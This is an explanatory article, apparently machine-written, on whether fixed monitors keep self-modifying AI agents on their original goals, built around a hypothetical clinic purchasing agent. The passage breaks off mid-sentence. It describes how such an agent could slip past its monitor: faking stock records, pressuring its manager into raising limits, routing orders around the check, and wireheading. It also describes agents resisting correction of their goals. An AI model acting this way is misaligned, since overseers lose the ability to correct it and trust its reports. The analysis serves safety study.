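# Goal preservation in self-modifying agents with fixed lower-level monitors

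## What it means for a monitor to preserve an agent's goals

A self-modifying agent can change the parts of itself that determine its later behaviour. It may rewrite its code, edit its instructions or overwrite its memory. It may also change itself by acting in the world, for example by ordering new hardware and moving onto it. The worry is goal drift, in which the agent gradually moves away from its original goal through steps that each look small. One proposed safeguard is to keep a simple component fixed beneath everything that changes and have it check what the rest of the agent does. Whether this keeps the agent pursuing its original goals depends on details that this basic proposal doesn't specify.

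Software agents that change themselves already exist. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that propose a change to themselves, evaluate it, keep it if it helps, and use the changed version in the next round. These systems differ in how much of the agent they can change, and the survey treats objective drift as part of their central challenge. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates revisions that last for one episode, changes that carry over into later interactions, and changes to the procedure that generates, evaluates or admits future updates. Changing the procedure that admits updates can cause a great deal of drift because every later change passes through it, whereas a revision that lasts for one episode can hardly cause any.

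### A purchasing agent for a clinic

A clinic might use a software agent to order its supplies. The goal, as the clinic's manager understands it, is to keep patients supplied without overspending. A planner forecasts demand, compares suppliers and places orders, and the agent can rewrite this planner as it learns. The planner is the upper level, the changeable part of an agent that plans, learns and chooses. A short routine below it has stayed the same since installation. Before each order, the routine adds up the month's spending, reads the stock records and compares both with stored limits of at most £10,000 a month and at least 200 doses of vaccine. The routine is a monitor, a simpler component that compares the upper level's plans, actions or updates with a standard.

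Nobody has changed the routine so far, but whether it stays unchanged depends on who or what has write access, the ability to alter a component by editing it or by acting on the world around it. The planner may have no permission to open the file that holds the limits, but it can still send the manager an alarming forecast that leads the manager to enter £15,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, explains why routes like this are hard to close. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller and is outside the game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it. Most formal theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. The clinic's planner is in Emmy's position, and so is the monitor, because its limits are stored on a disk in a building where people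 with passwords walk around.

### What the monitor's verdict does

Suppose the agent rewrites its planner, and the new version favours bulk deals too heavily. In its first week, it proposes a £14,000 order of gloves and no vaccine. The routine detects the overspend. What happens next depends on the routine's authority, meaning the effect its verdict has.

If the routine can only advise, it writes a warning to a log. The gloves arrive anyway unless the planner's code responds to warnings or a person reads the log in time. The agent can also rewrite the planner to skip the log, so warnings influence its planning only as long as its changeable code uses them.

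If the routine can block purchases, it stops the £14,000 order. But the planner that proposed the order is still running, and the next day it can propose £9,900 of gloves, which the routine will allow. The routine also can't get the vaccine ordered, because it can only stop orders, not place them. Blocking works for limits on what an agent may do, but it works badly for most goals, because they require getting something done.

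The routine intervenes earlier if it refuses the planner update. It then acts as a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change to an agent, and the glove-buying planner never becomes part of the successor, the agent that exists after a self-modification. But the gate has to evaluate the new planner from a trial, perhaps a replay of last March's orders, and a planner that does well on those orders can still do badly in flu season. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also proves that, in the fully general case, any gate that always finishes must accept some non-improvements or reject some genuine improvements.

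The routine might instead supply the reward. The planner then earns a point for every day on which both limits hold, and it learns to repeat whatever earned points before. This gives the monitor more influence over the upper level than any veto could, but it also rewards the planner for exploiting the monitor's errors. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Steve Omohundro describes a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the register as large as possible, a small sub-program that increments the register does better than any amount of chess. A goal of winning actual games does not have this weakness. The clinic's routine reads stock records and does not check the fridge, so a planner that logs each delivery when it places the order could collect its daily point with no vaccine on the shelf.

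### Omohundro's argument that agents protect their own goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues, roughly, that a capable agent would protect its goals without help, in which case a monitor may be unnecessary. The argument assumes the agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number for how well it meets the agent's goal. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected number, and its possible actions include changing its own software. If it considers replacing its utility function, it judges the replacement by the current one. Its later self would pursue something else, so the current function gives that future a low number and the agent declines the change.

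The talk describes an agent that loves books and acquires, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them. By the agent's original standard, a book-burning agent is worse than one that does nothing. On this account, agents would resist even mild changes to their goals. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers too, and concludes that the robot would resist because it would end up playing less chess.

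Omohundro calls the tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless explicitly counteracted, and he allows for exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that the agent succeeds by rewriting what is stored. The function might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it doesn't use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a preference for retaliating even to its own detriment, then show its opponents this new preference to deter them. The 2013 essay adds that a defeated system would bargain, accepting altered goals that keep part of the old ones rather than be destroyed.

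In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument's basic premise, that instrumental rationality (taking the means to one's ends) requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose the clinic's planner drops the goal of supplying patients on Tuesday. It is then not failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. An obvious reply is that the planner makes its choice while it still has the old goal, and the choice is bad by that goal. Their argument is compatible with the weaker claim that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely. But if their argument succeeds, an agent could drop its goals without being irrational, and nobody could infer stable goals from competence alone.

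Even if Omohundro is right, an agent may still need a monitor. An agent would reject bad updates unaided if it could foresee what each change would do and judged the change by its current goals (formal versions of the argument make these conditions exact). The clinic's planner may meet neither condition, because nobody has written its goal down as a function and its forecasts of its own future behaviour are guesses. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds in a theoretical model that imperfect optimisation can make alignment decay exponentially through self-modification. A monitor might therefore catch bad updates that the agent would accept, especially if the agent plans badly.

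Omohundro's reasoning gives reason to doubt that a monitor would be enough. He argued that an agent has reason to protect the utility function it has, which may differ from the standard stored in the monitor. If they differ, the monitor is an obstacle, and Omohundro expected a capable agent to treat barriers to self-modification as problems to solve. An agent that could not change its own code might build proxy agents to do the forbidden computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of the code and rewrite that layer instead. An agent whose utility function matches the standard has reason to protect the monitor, since Omohundro also predicted in 2008 that agents would protect their utility measurement systems from corruption. A fixed monitor is therefore safest with an agent that already shares its standard and so needs monitoring least.

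### What "lower level" means

Calling the monitor "lower-level" can be confusing because the phrase has several meanings, and a monitor may fit some of them and not others. A component can be lower because it is simpler. The clinic's routine is lower in this sense, since a person could read all of it in an afternoon. A component can also be lower because it is closer to the hardware, as an operating system is compared with the programs that run on it. The clinic's routine might be lower in this sense if it ran inside the payment terminal, but not if it were an ordinary program on the same server as the planner. Finally, a component can be lower because another component controls it. The clinic's routine is not lower than the planner in this sense, because it can veto the planner's purchases.

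Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, uses "level" in a different sense in a published dialogue with the language model Claude. The dialogue is about "hierarchical agency", in which agents are composed of other agents, as a corporation is composed of departments. The whole is the top level and its parts are the lower level. The top level need not be powerful. A university's tea society, for example, is a level above its student members but can get them to do very little. A commenter on the dialogue doubted that the components of future AI systems will behave much like agents. The clinic's routine certainly does not, since it only compares numbers.

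Even between an agent and its successor, it is hard to say which one holds the power. *Embedded Agency* points out that the initial agent holds all the power in one respect, because it decides what successor to make, while the successor holds all the power in another, because it is far more intelligent. A monitor and an upper level can stand in much the same relation, since the monitor decides whether an order goes through but the upper level decides what the monitor gets to examine.

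By definition, a monitor is "lower" only in the sense that it is simple. A designer has to provide hardware protection and independence from the planner's commands separately.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A monitor can judge an agent against a fixed baseline or a rolling one. The designer sets a fixed baseline at the start, and it stays the same when the rest of the agent changes. The system replaces a rolling baseline after each accepted change, so the monitor compares each version only with the previous one.

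A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the clinic's original planner scores 100 on a standard trial, and the gate accepts any update that scores no more than 1% below the baseline. With a rolling baseline, each update is compared with the version before it, so in the worst case the planner's score after n updates is 100 × 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90 after 10 updates, 50 after 69, and 37 after 100, even though every update met the rule. With a fixed baseline, every update is compared with the original score of 100, so the measured score cannot fall below 99 however many updates there are.

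Once the planner has improved, a fixed baseline can allow a large loss in a single update. If the planner had reached 130, a fixed baseline would let one bad update take it down to 99, whereas a rolling baseline would block anything under 128.7. A gate can apply both tests.

Medical regulation has a real version of the same choice. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study rules under which a manufacturer could update diagnostic software without a fresh review each time. Performance has several endpoints, such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software catches) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). A new version f′ is an acceptable update to a reference version f if, for every endpoint k,

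m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k,

and if f′ also beats f outright on at least one endpoint. Here m_k is the score on endpoint k and ε_k is the margin of tolerated loss. One simple policy, aACP-Baseline, takes the first approved version as the reference. Another, aACP-Reset, takes the version currently in use, which encourages the software to go on improving.

The rule permits trades between endpoints, and these can add up over successive updates. In the clinic, an update that saves a little money and runs out of vaccine slightly more often would pass, and against a rolling baseline the next update could do the same. Feng and colleagues use a term from drug testing, bio-creep, for gradual deterioration through repeated approvals. In their simulations, which assumed a constant patient population and data source, bio-creep was frequent under simple policies with no guarantee on error rates. Policies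 that controlled errors across the whole sequence of tests reduced it while refusing few additional good updates.

Only the *measured* score is guaranteed not to fall below 99, because the test can make errors. If it wrongly passes harmful updates 5% of the time, then on average five of every 100 harmful proposals will get through. If the errors are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This is true whether the baseline is fixed or rolling. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee for a single round from a guarantee for the whole process, and proposes a gate that controls the expected proportion of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. Capping this proportion helps, but a long run can still accumulate many bad updates, since 5% of 1,000 accepted updates is 50.

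### Three things a monitor could preserve

Saying that a monitor "held" can mean three different things: the monitor's own code survived, the agent still passes the monitor's test, or the agent still pursues the goal the monitor was installed to preserve.

Preserving the routine's code is easiest, because a read-only chip will do it. But the chip can keep working while the planner sends its orders through a new supplier portal that bypasses it. A stable test outcome requires that the test still runs and that the agent still passes, and a planner that logs deliveries before they arrive meets both conditions. The records show 200 doses and spending under £10,000, but patients go home without their injections. The manager cared only about the pursuit of the goal, which the routine does not measure directly.

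A monitor can also undermine a goal by enforcing its standard. During an outbreak the clinic may need to spend £12,000 on vaccine in one month, and a routine that blocks the order to stay within its limit defeats its own purpose. If prices rise, the manager can raise the limit to match without changing the goal. A fixed standard can also stop matching the goal just because time passes, as happens in learners whose fixed checkers become inaccurate while the rest of the system improves.

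An account of any fixed monitor therefore has to specify what is fixed, who can change it, what it can observe, and what its verdict does. In the clinic, the code and the two limits are fixed. The manager can change them, and so can the planner if it can persuade the manager. The routine observes invoices and stock records. Its verdict may add a line to a log, block an order, reject a planner, or give a point of reward, and the manager who installed the routine may never have decided which.

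## Goertzel's design with a fixed goal evaluator

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel formalised the problem of goal drift in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008) but proved nothing about it. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), he proposed a design meant to prevent the drift. He called an agent steadfast if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and he treated this as a separate problem from choosing good goals. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel realised that his design already contained something similar, a fixed component that scores possible futures.

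### The seven components

Goertzel called the design a meta-architecture because many different AI systems could go inside it. It has seven parts.

| Component | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it meets the goal | No; it sits outside the rest of the system |
| Historical Repository | Stores the system's past states and actions, and information about its environment | Its contents grow; Goertzel later listed its structure among the parts a designer might fix |
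| Operating Program | Governs what the system does | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates the odds that a given Operating Program leads to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on whatever objective it receives | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find new Searchers, Predictors and Operating Programs, and divides computing resources among these searches | No |

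The Goal Evaluator is a monitor with a fixed baseline, and the Metaprogram is a gate. The Metaprogram evaluates a new Searcher by the programs it finds, using the Predictor to estimate how good they are. It evaluates a new Predictor by the Tester's results. These evaluations therefore depend on how the Goal Evaluator scores futures and how the Tester scores forecasts, neither of which the system can change.

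### Replacing the clinic's planner

In this design the clinic's planner would be the Operating Program. A replacement begins when the Metaprogram allots computing time to finding a better planner and the Searcher returns some candidates. For each candidate P, the Predictor estimates the probability p(W | P) that running P leads to a future W. The Goal Evaluator gives each future a score U(W). The Metaprogram combines the two into an expected score,

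V(P) = Σ p(W | P) × U(W), summed over the possible futures W,

and installs the program with the highest one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month with enough vaccine and no overspending scores 1, a month with enough vaccine and some overspending scores 0.5, and a month in which the vaccine runs out scores 0. The Predictor estimates the chances of these outcomes under the current planner at 80%, 10% and 10%, for an expected score of 0.85. For a candidate planner, it estimates 90%, 6% and 4%, for an expected score of 0.93, so the Metaprogram installs the candidate.

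The Predictor could be wrong. If the candidate's real chances are 60%, 10% and 30%, its expected score is 0.65, and the clinic has a worse planner even though the Goal Evaluator worked correctly. The design can partly recover. The Historical Repository records the shortages, the Tester lowers the Predictor's score for failing to forecast them, and the Metaprogram can search for a better one. But the repository only has records of planners that have run, so backtesting can't show how well a Predictor would forecast a planner unlike any of them. Self-improvement is likely to produce such planners.

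The Metaprogram uses the Goal Evaluator's scores when it compares programs. Once the new planner is running, it can place orders that the comparison did not cover.

### The conjecture

The Goal Evaluator scores futures that include the internal state of the system's own programs. Goertzel used this to protect the architecture by assuming that the goal includes preserving it, so a future without the Tester scores worse than the same future with it. He conjectured that one could prove that the system will maintain its architecture while seeking to maximise its goal, provided that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware.

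The reasoning resembles Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals, except that the goal is in a separate component the agent can't rewrite. If a candidate planner would dismantle the Tester, the Predictor forecasts this, the Goal Evaluator gives the result a low score, and the Metaprogram rejects the candidate.

Goertzel made preserving the architecture one subgoal among others, so a planner that destroys the architecture can still score higher than one that keeps it. Suppose keeping the architecture is worth 0.3 and supplying patients is worth up to 0.7. A planner that keeps the architecture and supplies patients half as well as possible scores 0.65. One that destroys the architecture and supplies patients 95% as well as possible scores 0.665, so the Metaprogram would install the second planner. A theorem would require that preserving the architecture be worth more than anything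 the system could gain by abandoning it.

In a comment on the post, Tim Tyler said that the first thing to prove was that such a system wouldn't wirehead, or get high scores by tampering with whatever produces them. Goertzel replied that it could do this only by modifying its architecture or its Goal Evaluator, so proving that these stay the same would be enough to rule out wireheading. But the clinic's planner could fool an evaluator that relied on stock records by logging deliveries early, without modifying its architecture or the evaluator. Goertzel excludes this case by assuming that the evaluator does its job correctly, so he assumes much of what a clinic would want the theorem to prove.

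Goertzel published no proof. In 2010 he wrote that he had got partway through one the day before, then turned to more practical matters. He later renamed the design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offers what he called an informal but careful argument that the design might keep its goals while radically improving its intelligence. His survey *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) still describes the argument as a sketch. One obstacle is that he wanted the design to work with practical, heuristic methods of searching for programs, unlike the proof-based Gödel machine, which he considered infeasible. He said it was unclear how much one would have to assume about those methods to get an interesting theorem without a hideously complex proof.

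### Who evaluates the evaluator

The Goal Evaluator could itself be a self-improving system with the same architecture. It would then need its own Goal Evaluator, which Goertzel called the Chinese Grandparent, and that one might need another. The series has to end in a different kind of evaluator. Goertzel suggested a human, hard-wired code, or Coherent Aggregated Volition, his proposal for combining the goals of many people.

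Hard-wired code stays the same, but it can't adapt when the world changes. The clinic's manager can adapt, but the planner can influence her. It can also influence an aggregate of many people's wishes, on a larger scale. Goertzel expected that dealing with a superhuman AI would change what people want, so a system that used such an aggregate would not follow their original goals forever.

Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not very hard if the designer restricts self-modification a little. He thought it was harder to build a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping its spirit, because the spirit of a goal is very subjective. For example, the clinic's limit of 200 doses might assume a vaccine that each patient needs twice. If a new vaccine works after one injection, 100 doses protect as many patients, but a fixed evaluator would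 count this as a shortage. Updating the limit to 100 seems faithful to the original goal, while updating it to zero because most patients recover from flu anyway does not. To distinguish these updates, an evaluator needs information about why the manager set the limit, which none of the seven components supplies.

Another commenter, Bob Mottram, argued that any goal more elaborate than survival will eventually break down in a changing world. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run, but thought designing for the medium term was still worthwhile. Ten years later, Goertzel (2020) tried making updates part of the goal. The agent's goal would be to achieve some beneficial aim, improve this goal in a way consistent with its original spirit, and fulfil the improved version. This gives the agent a reason to update its goal, but somebody still has to say what the original spirit was.

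### Changing an agent without editing it

In Goertzel's design, the system can't edit its fixed parts, but it can still build a successor or get someone else to change its code through ordinary actions in the world. The clinic's planner could pay an outside company for a forecasting service and then order whatever the service recommends, or book a contractor for a server upgrade that happens to replace the Metaprogram. A rule for self-modification that applied only when the planner edits its own files would cover neither decision. There is also no clear line between self-modification and these other decisions, because whether a change to some code would be good or bad is the same kind of question whoever the code belongs to.

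One reply is that the planner can take ordinary actions only because a higher-level procedure selected it. If that procedure were good enough, it would select only planners that follow its decisions, including those about self-modification. On this view, the objection depends on the planner being better at prediction than the procedure that selected it.

The reply fits Goertzel's design fairly well, because his Metaprogram chooses planners by their predicted consequences and doesn't need a special category for self-modification. If the Predictor's forecast includes the contractor's visit, the Goal Evaluator gives that future a low score. The forecasting service is a harder case because all seven components remain in place. The subgoal of preserving the architecture therefore doesn't count against it, even though the clinic's purchasing decisions now come from somewhere else. The Goal Evaluator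 could give it a low score only for bad results.

Both cases also depend on the Predictor remaining able to predict what each new planner will do, including after that planner has learned more. The system can improve both, but nothing in the design makes the Predictor improve as fast as the planner, and the reply fails if the planner gets ahead.

### Metagoals

Goertzel came to doubt the fixed parts. In 2021 he compared a fixed GOLEM, in which the Metaprogram, Tester, Goal Evaluator and repository structure never change, with an adaptive one in which everything can change. He thought the fixed version would make safety easier to prove, but that the adaptive version would learn better and avoid permanently constraining an advanced system with requirements from a much less advanced one.

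By 2024, when he wrote *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel had a strong feeling that immutable parts, guardrails and AI guardians would not work for AI at or above the human level. A system with some adaptable parts will often find ways to work around the fixed ones. It can also ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change them, which is why he called immutability "not terribly realistic". A precise copy of human goals might not be coherent, since those goals are ambiguous and still evolving. These are reasons to doubt both assumptions of the 2010 conjecture, that the evaluator is right and that nobody interferes with the hardware.

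His alternative is a metagoal, a goal about how the agent's other goals may change. The agent spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some of it on the metagoal. In the simplest version, each change to the goals must be smaller than the last:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1.

Here G(t) is the agent's set of goals at time t, N is the interval between comparisons, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If one revision moves the goals by 10 units and c is 0.9, the next must move them by less than 9 and the one after by less than 8.1. The total movement from that first revision onward stays below 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 units.

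This rule uses a rolling baseline with a shrinking tolerance. It keeps changes from accumulating endlessly, as they can under a constant tolerance, but it never compares the agent with the original. It also doesn't limit the size of the first change. If the goals don't change at all during one interval, the rule forbids any later change, including a correction that the manager wants.

Goertzel used the contraction mapping theorem to support the metagoal. A rule F that maps each point in a space to a point in the same space is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. Applying a contraction repeatedly leads from every starting point to the same final point, which F leaves unchanged. Goertzel represented the agent's possible states as a probability distribution and treated F as the change in this distribution over one long period. He argued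 that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, so the agent settles into a steady pattern. He expected random events to keep causing small, stable fluctuations in its goals.

This argument has a gap because the metagoal compares an agent with its own past, whereas the theorem requires two different agents to become more alike. Two agents that never change their goals are stable, but their goals stay as far apart as they started. If F were a contraction over all possible goals, the result would be worse for goal preservation, because every agent would end up with the same distribution of goals, even if one was built to supply a clinic and another to sell it gloves. The theorem could help preserve the original goal only if it applied within a region around that goal, and then something would have to keep the agent inside the region.

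Goertzel presented the mathematics as semi-formal and listed seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the agent might put too little effort into the metagoal, or rare shocks might undo a long period of stability. The measure d might miss an important change, as it would in the clinic if it compared only spending limits and the planner dropped the goal of getting patients their vaccine. Self-modifications outside the metagoal's scope might also gradually weaken its influence. This last failure is especially serious for a design without fixed parts, because the metagoal is protected only by the agent's continued pursuit of it.

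In further versions, the metagoal and the measure d can change too, as long as their changes also shrink. Goertzel also proposed metagoals for what he called moderated goal evolution, which control the pace of change without trying to stop it. One of them limits the change in each interval to some amount k, so after 1,000 intervals the goals could be as much as 1,000k from where they began. A hybrid metagoal would let the agent choose between stability and moderated evolution according to its situation. If its ordinary goals went badly unmet for a long time, as when a clinic agent kept failing to find vaccine, it would lean towards changing them. If neither policy seemed compatible with its survival or growth, it could set both aside.

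A system with a metagoal therefore has no fixed reference and no guarantee about where its goals end up. Goertzel accepted this. He wanted to bias an AI's development in a good direction and thought it foolish to expect strong control over an advanced self-modifying system. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) applies some of these ideas to the design of conversational agents, using a contraction condition and two "overgoals", one that favours caution and continuity and one that favours exploration.

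Goertzel's more recent essay, *Goals That Grow Back*, written just before the AGI-26 conference, again uses a gate and a reference point. It distinguishes a goal that an agent stores from one that it possesses. If someone deletes the written statement of a possessed goal, the agent's memory, reasoning and self-repair regenerate an equivalent one that again controls its behaviour. Goertzel imagines a dial that shows how far the agent is from securely holding the goal. A gate on deliberate changes can't keep the reading low by itself, because forgetting and corruption also raise it. Regrowth alone isn't enough either, because a single approved change may be too big for the agent to recover from.

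Whether drift stays limited depends on how much repair happens between changes. Suppose each change, with the damage around it, adds 4 points to the dial. If repair then removes half of the total reading, the dial never goes above 8. If repair removes only 3 points each time, the reading passes 100 within 100 changes, though no single change looks alarming. Goertzel wanted the gate to compare drift with repair before every change, and he proposed measuring recovery by deliberately damaging copies of his own agents. He had not yet run those experiments when he wrote the essay.

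A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that the dial detects movement away from the current goal but not whether that movement is damage or a justified revision. An agent that firmly holds a mistaken goal could therefore restore that goal after someone corrects it. This is the same as the 2010 problem of keeping a goal's spirit, and regrowth might make it worse because it gives the agent a way to resist the correction.

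### Consulting a stored original

Another way to keep to the spirit of a goal is to preserve a copy of the mind that first understood it and consult that copy. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could keep an institution's values unchanged for millions of years, develops this idea in detail. It treats storage as the easy part, since error-correcting codes can make accidental corruption extremely unlikely and copies in many places protect the information from local disasters. But these measures don't stop an agent's values from changing as it learns, because learning changes the agent even when the computation is correct.

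The proposal is therefore to start a fresh copy of the original whenever a situation is new or the stakes are high. The copy has had no chance to drift, and the institution tells it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Everyday systems would try to do what this process would recommend, and the institution would often reset them to a tested state. The copy could interpret the goal as well as score futures, whereas Goertzel's fixed evaluator can only score them. In the clinic, the stored original might be an AI that had discussed the goal at length with the manager when she installed the system. When the new single-injection vaccine arrived, a copy of that AI could recognise that the 200 doses were a way of protecting a certain number of patients.

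The copy still has to learn about the changed world, and that could shift its values too. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three signs that a better-informed version has drifted rather than just learned something. The first is that its wishes clearly contradict the original values. The second is that a less-informed version, given a short, faithful summary of the better-informed version's reasoning, is confident that the latter has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken. The third is that its judgement depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. To catch this, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them compare their conclusions.

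A majority vote can also reduce random errors. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority of three will be wrong about 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.9%. Voting doesn't help when all the copies share a flaw or receive the same misleading briefing. The regress of evaluators therefore returns, because someone has to decide how to brief the copies. The report suggests letting some copies advise on how to brief the others, which makes the briefing less arbitrary but doesn't remove the arbitrariness entirely.

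*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to avoid, though the paper's arguments don't rule out every source of drift. It assumes that people can build AI systems that share their goals, and it needs only AI of roughly human ability. Supervision is also easiest when the supervisors are at least as capable as the systems they test. If the institution wanted stronger systems, it might improve them in small steps and have several slightly weaker testers check each new one. It could also prevent its systems from encountering arguments that cause trouble, or stop technological progress altogether. Goertzel's designs, by contrast, were meant for an AI that improves itself radically, and a stored original from before the improvement might not understand what it was asked to judge.

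## Agents that judge changes by their current goals

Goertzel wanted a theorem that a self-modifying system would keep its goals, but he only produced a sketch. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved such a theorem for a simpler and more idealised agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, working out when Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals holds. Their agent can rewrite itself at every step and has no monitor or fixed goal evaluator. Whether it keeps its goal depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

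### A model in which every action can change the agent

In the usual model, an agent acts, its environment returns a percept (whatever the agent observes next), and the agent acts again. A policy π is the rule that picks each action from the history so far. A utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its future scores. It multiplies a score k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. The largest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

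Everitt and colleagues turn each action into a pair,

a = (w, π′),

where w is what the agent does in the world and π′ is the policy it will use at the next step. In a second version the agent picks its next utility function u′ instead, then follows the best policy for that function. An agent that leaves itself alone picks what it already has. Self-modification is therefore free and unlimited, which exaggerates what a real agent could do. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A program that learns chess by trial and error still follows one rule for turning its history into moves, and the learning is part of that rule.

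The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether its move was legal and on who has just won. The agent's utility function is the latest reward. The designer wants the agent to play chess well, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

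### Three ways to value the future

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and honest chess earns an average of 0.3 per step, for a discounted total of 3. Whether the agent types the command depends on its value function, the formula it uses to rate each action. In the formulas below, h is the history after the action and the next percept, E is the expected value, and V(h, π) is the discounted total from then on if policy π chooses the actions.

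A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then:

Q(a) = E[u′(h) + γ × V′(h, π)],

where V′ also uses the later functions. Typing the command makes every future step score 1, for a total of 10, so the agent types it. Theorem 14 in the paper proves that for any hedonistic agent, always choosing the function that returns 1 is optimal. The agent's chess can then be as bad as you like. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to collect more scores, though it might also not mind if somebody switches it off.

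An ignorant agent scores the future with its current function, but it assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions:

Q(a) = E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π)].

The agent predicts that it will play the same chess after typing the command, so it expects a total of 3 either way. Theorem 15 shows that this kind of agent is indifferent to self-modification, and it may wreck itself by accident. A designer can easily build such an agent by treating it as outside the world.

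A realistic agent also uses its current function, but it predicts that the new policy will choose its later actions:

Q(a) = E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π′)].

The realistic formula differs from the ignorant one only in the prime on the last π. A player that scores 1 for every position has no reason to look for good moves. If its average reward would fall to 0.05, typing the command is worth 0.5 and honest play is worth 3, so the realistic agent doesn't type the command.

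Theorem 16 generalises this. Let Q₁ be the realistic value according to the agent's original utility function, π₁ its original policy, and π_t the policy it has at step t after any number of changes. If π₁ was optimal, then

Q₁(π_t(h)) = Q₁(π₁(h))

at every step. In other words, the agent's actual choice is always as good, by the original standard, as the choice the original policy would have made. The proof goes one step at a time. If today's policy is optimal and it picked a successor that would act worse after some possible percept, that choice would itself have a lower expected value, so today's policy wasn't optimal after all. Setting the agent's mistakes to zero in their own later model, Tětek and colleagues recovered the result with the qualification that the equality holds with probability 1.

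Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy. It also doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still replace its code with faster code that chooses the same actions.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, since they define its value function as what they want it to maximise. The more useful finding is that the agent has to meet two conditions, foreseeing how a change will affect its behaviour and judging the result by its current goal. The ignorant agent fails the first condition, and the hedonistic agent fails the second.

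### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers the agent's utility function but not the information that function receives. The chess agent could leave its function alone and tamper with the program that reports the reward, just as the clinic's planner could log deliveries early. The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility don't depend on changes it has made to itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a case that this assumption excludes, where an agent may gain by changing its utility function because others can partly see it, as in Omohundro's example of deterrence.

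The guarantee also holds only on-policy, meaning for histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor could have a terrible plan for a certain chess position, but Everitt and colleagues consider this harmless because the agent would never reach that position.

A bigger problem is that the agent protects a wrong goal just as well as a right one. If the clinic's manager wrote the original utility function badly, a realistic agent would resist her attempts to fix it. If she built the agent to revise its utility function as it learned what she wanted, it would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. The agent may also remove its habit of exploring, since trying unfamiliar suppliers usually lowers expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to the people who set and enforce the goal, whom such an agent would treat as part of the environment to shape.

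An agent can become uncorrectable without resisting anybody. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that changes that improve performance can destroy the conditions for learning from later feedback. Suppose the clinic's planner becomes so flexible that it can memorise every correction separately. The manager complains about an order of gloves, and the planner fixes that order but makes the same mistake with aprons. To avoid this, the range of models that the agent's changes can reach has to stay bounded relative to its data, according to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025). Passing a validation test isn't enough. A perfect realistic agent would count the lost learning against a change if its goal depended on that learning, but a gate that checks only test scores would not detect the loss.

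### When the agent makes small mistakes

Theorem 16 applies only to an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, uses the same model but relaxes this requirement. Their ε-optimiser chooses actions whose expected total utility is within ε of the best available.

With a small ε this sounds harmless, and from the point of view of the first step it is. The trouble comes from discounting. A loss of δ that the agent faces at step t counts at step 1 as only γ^(t−1) × δ, so the agent can accept it whenever that product is no more than ε. Since nobody can lose more than the largest possible total, the expected loss at step t is at most

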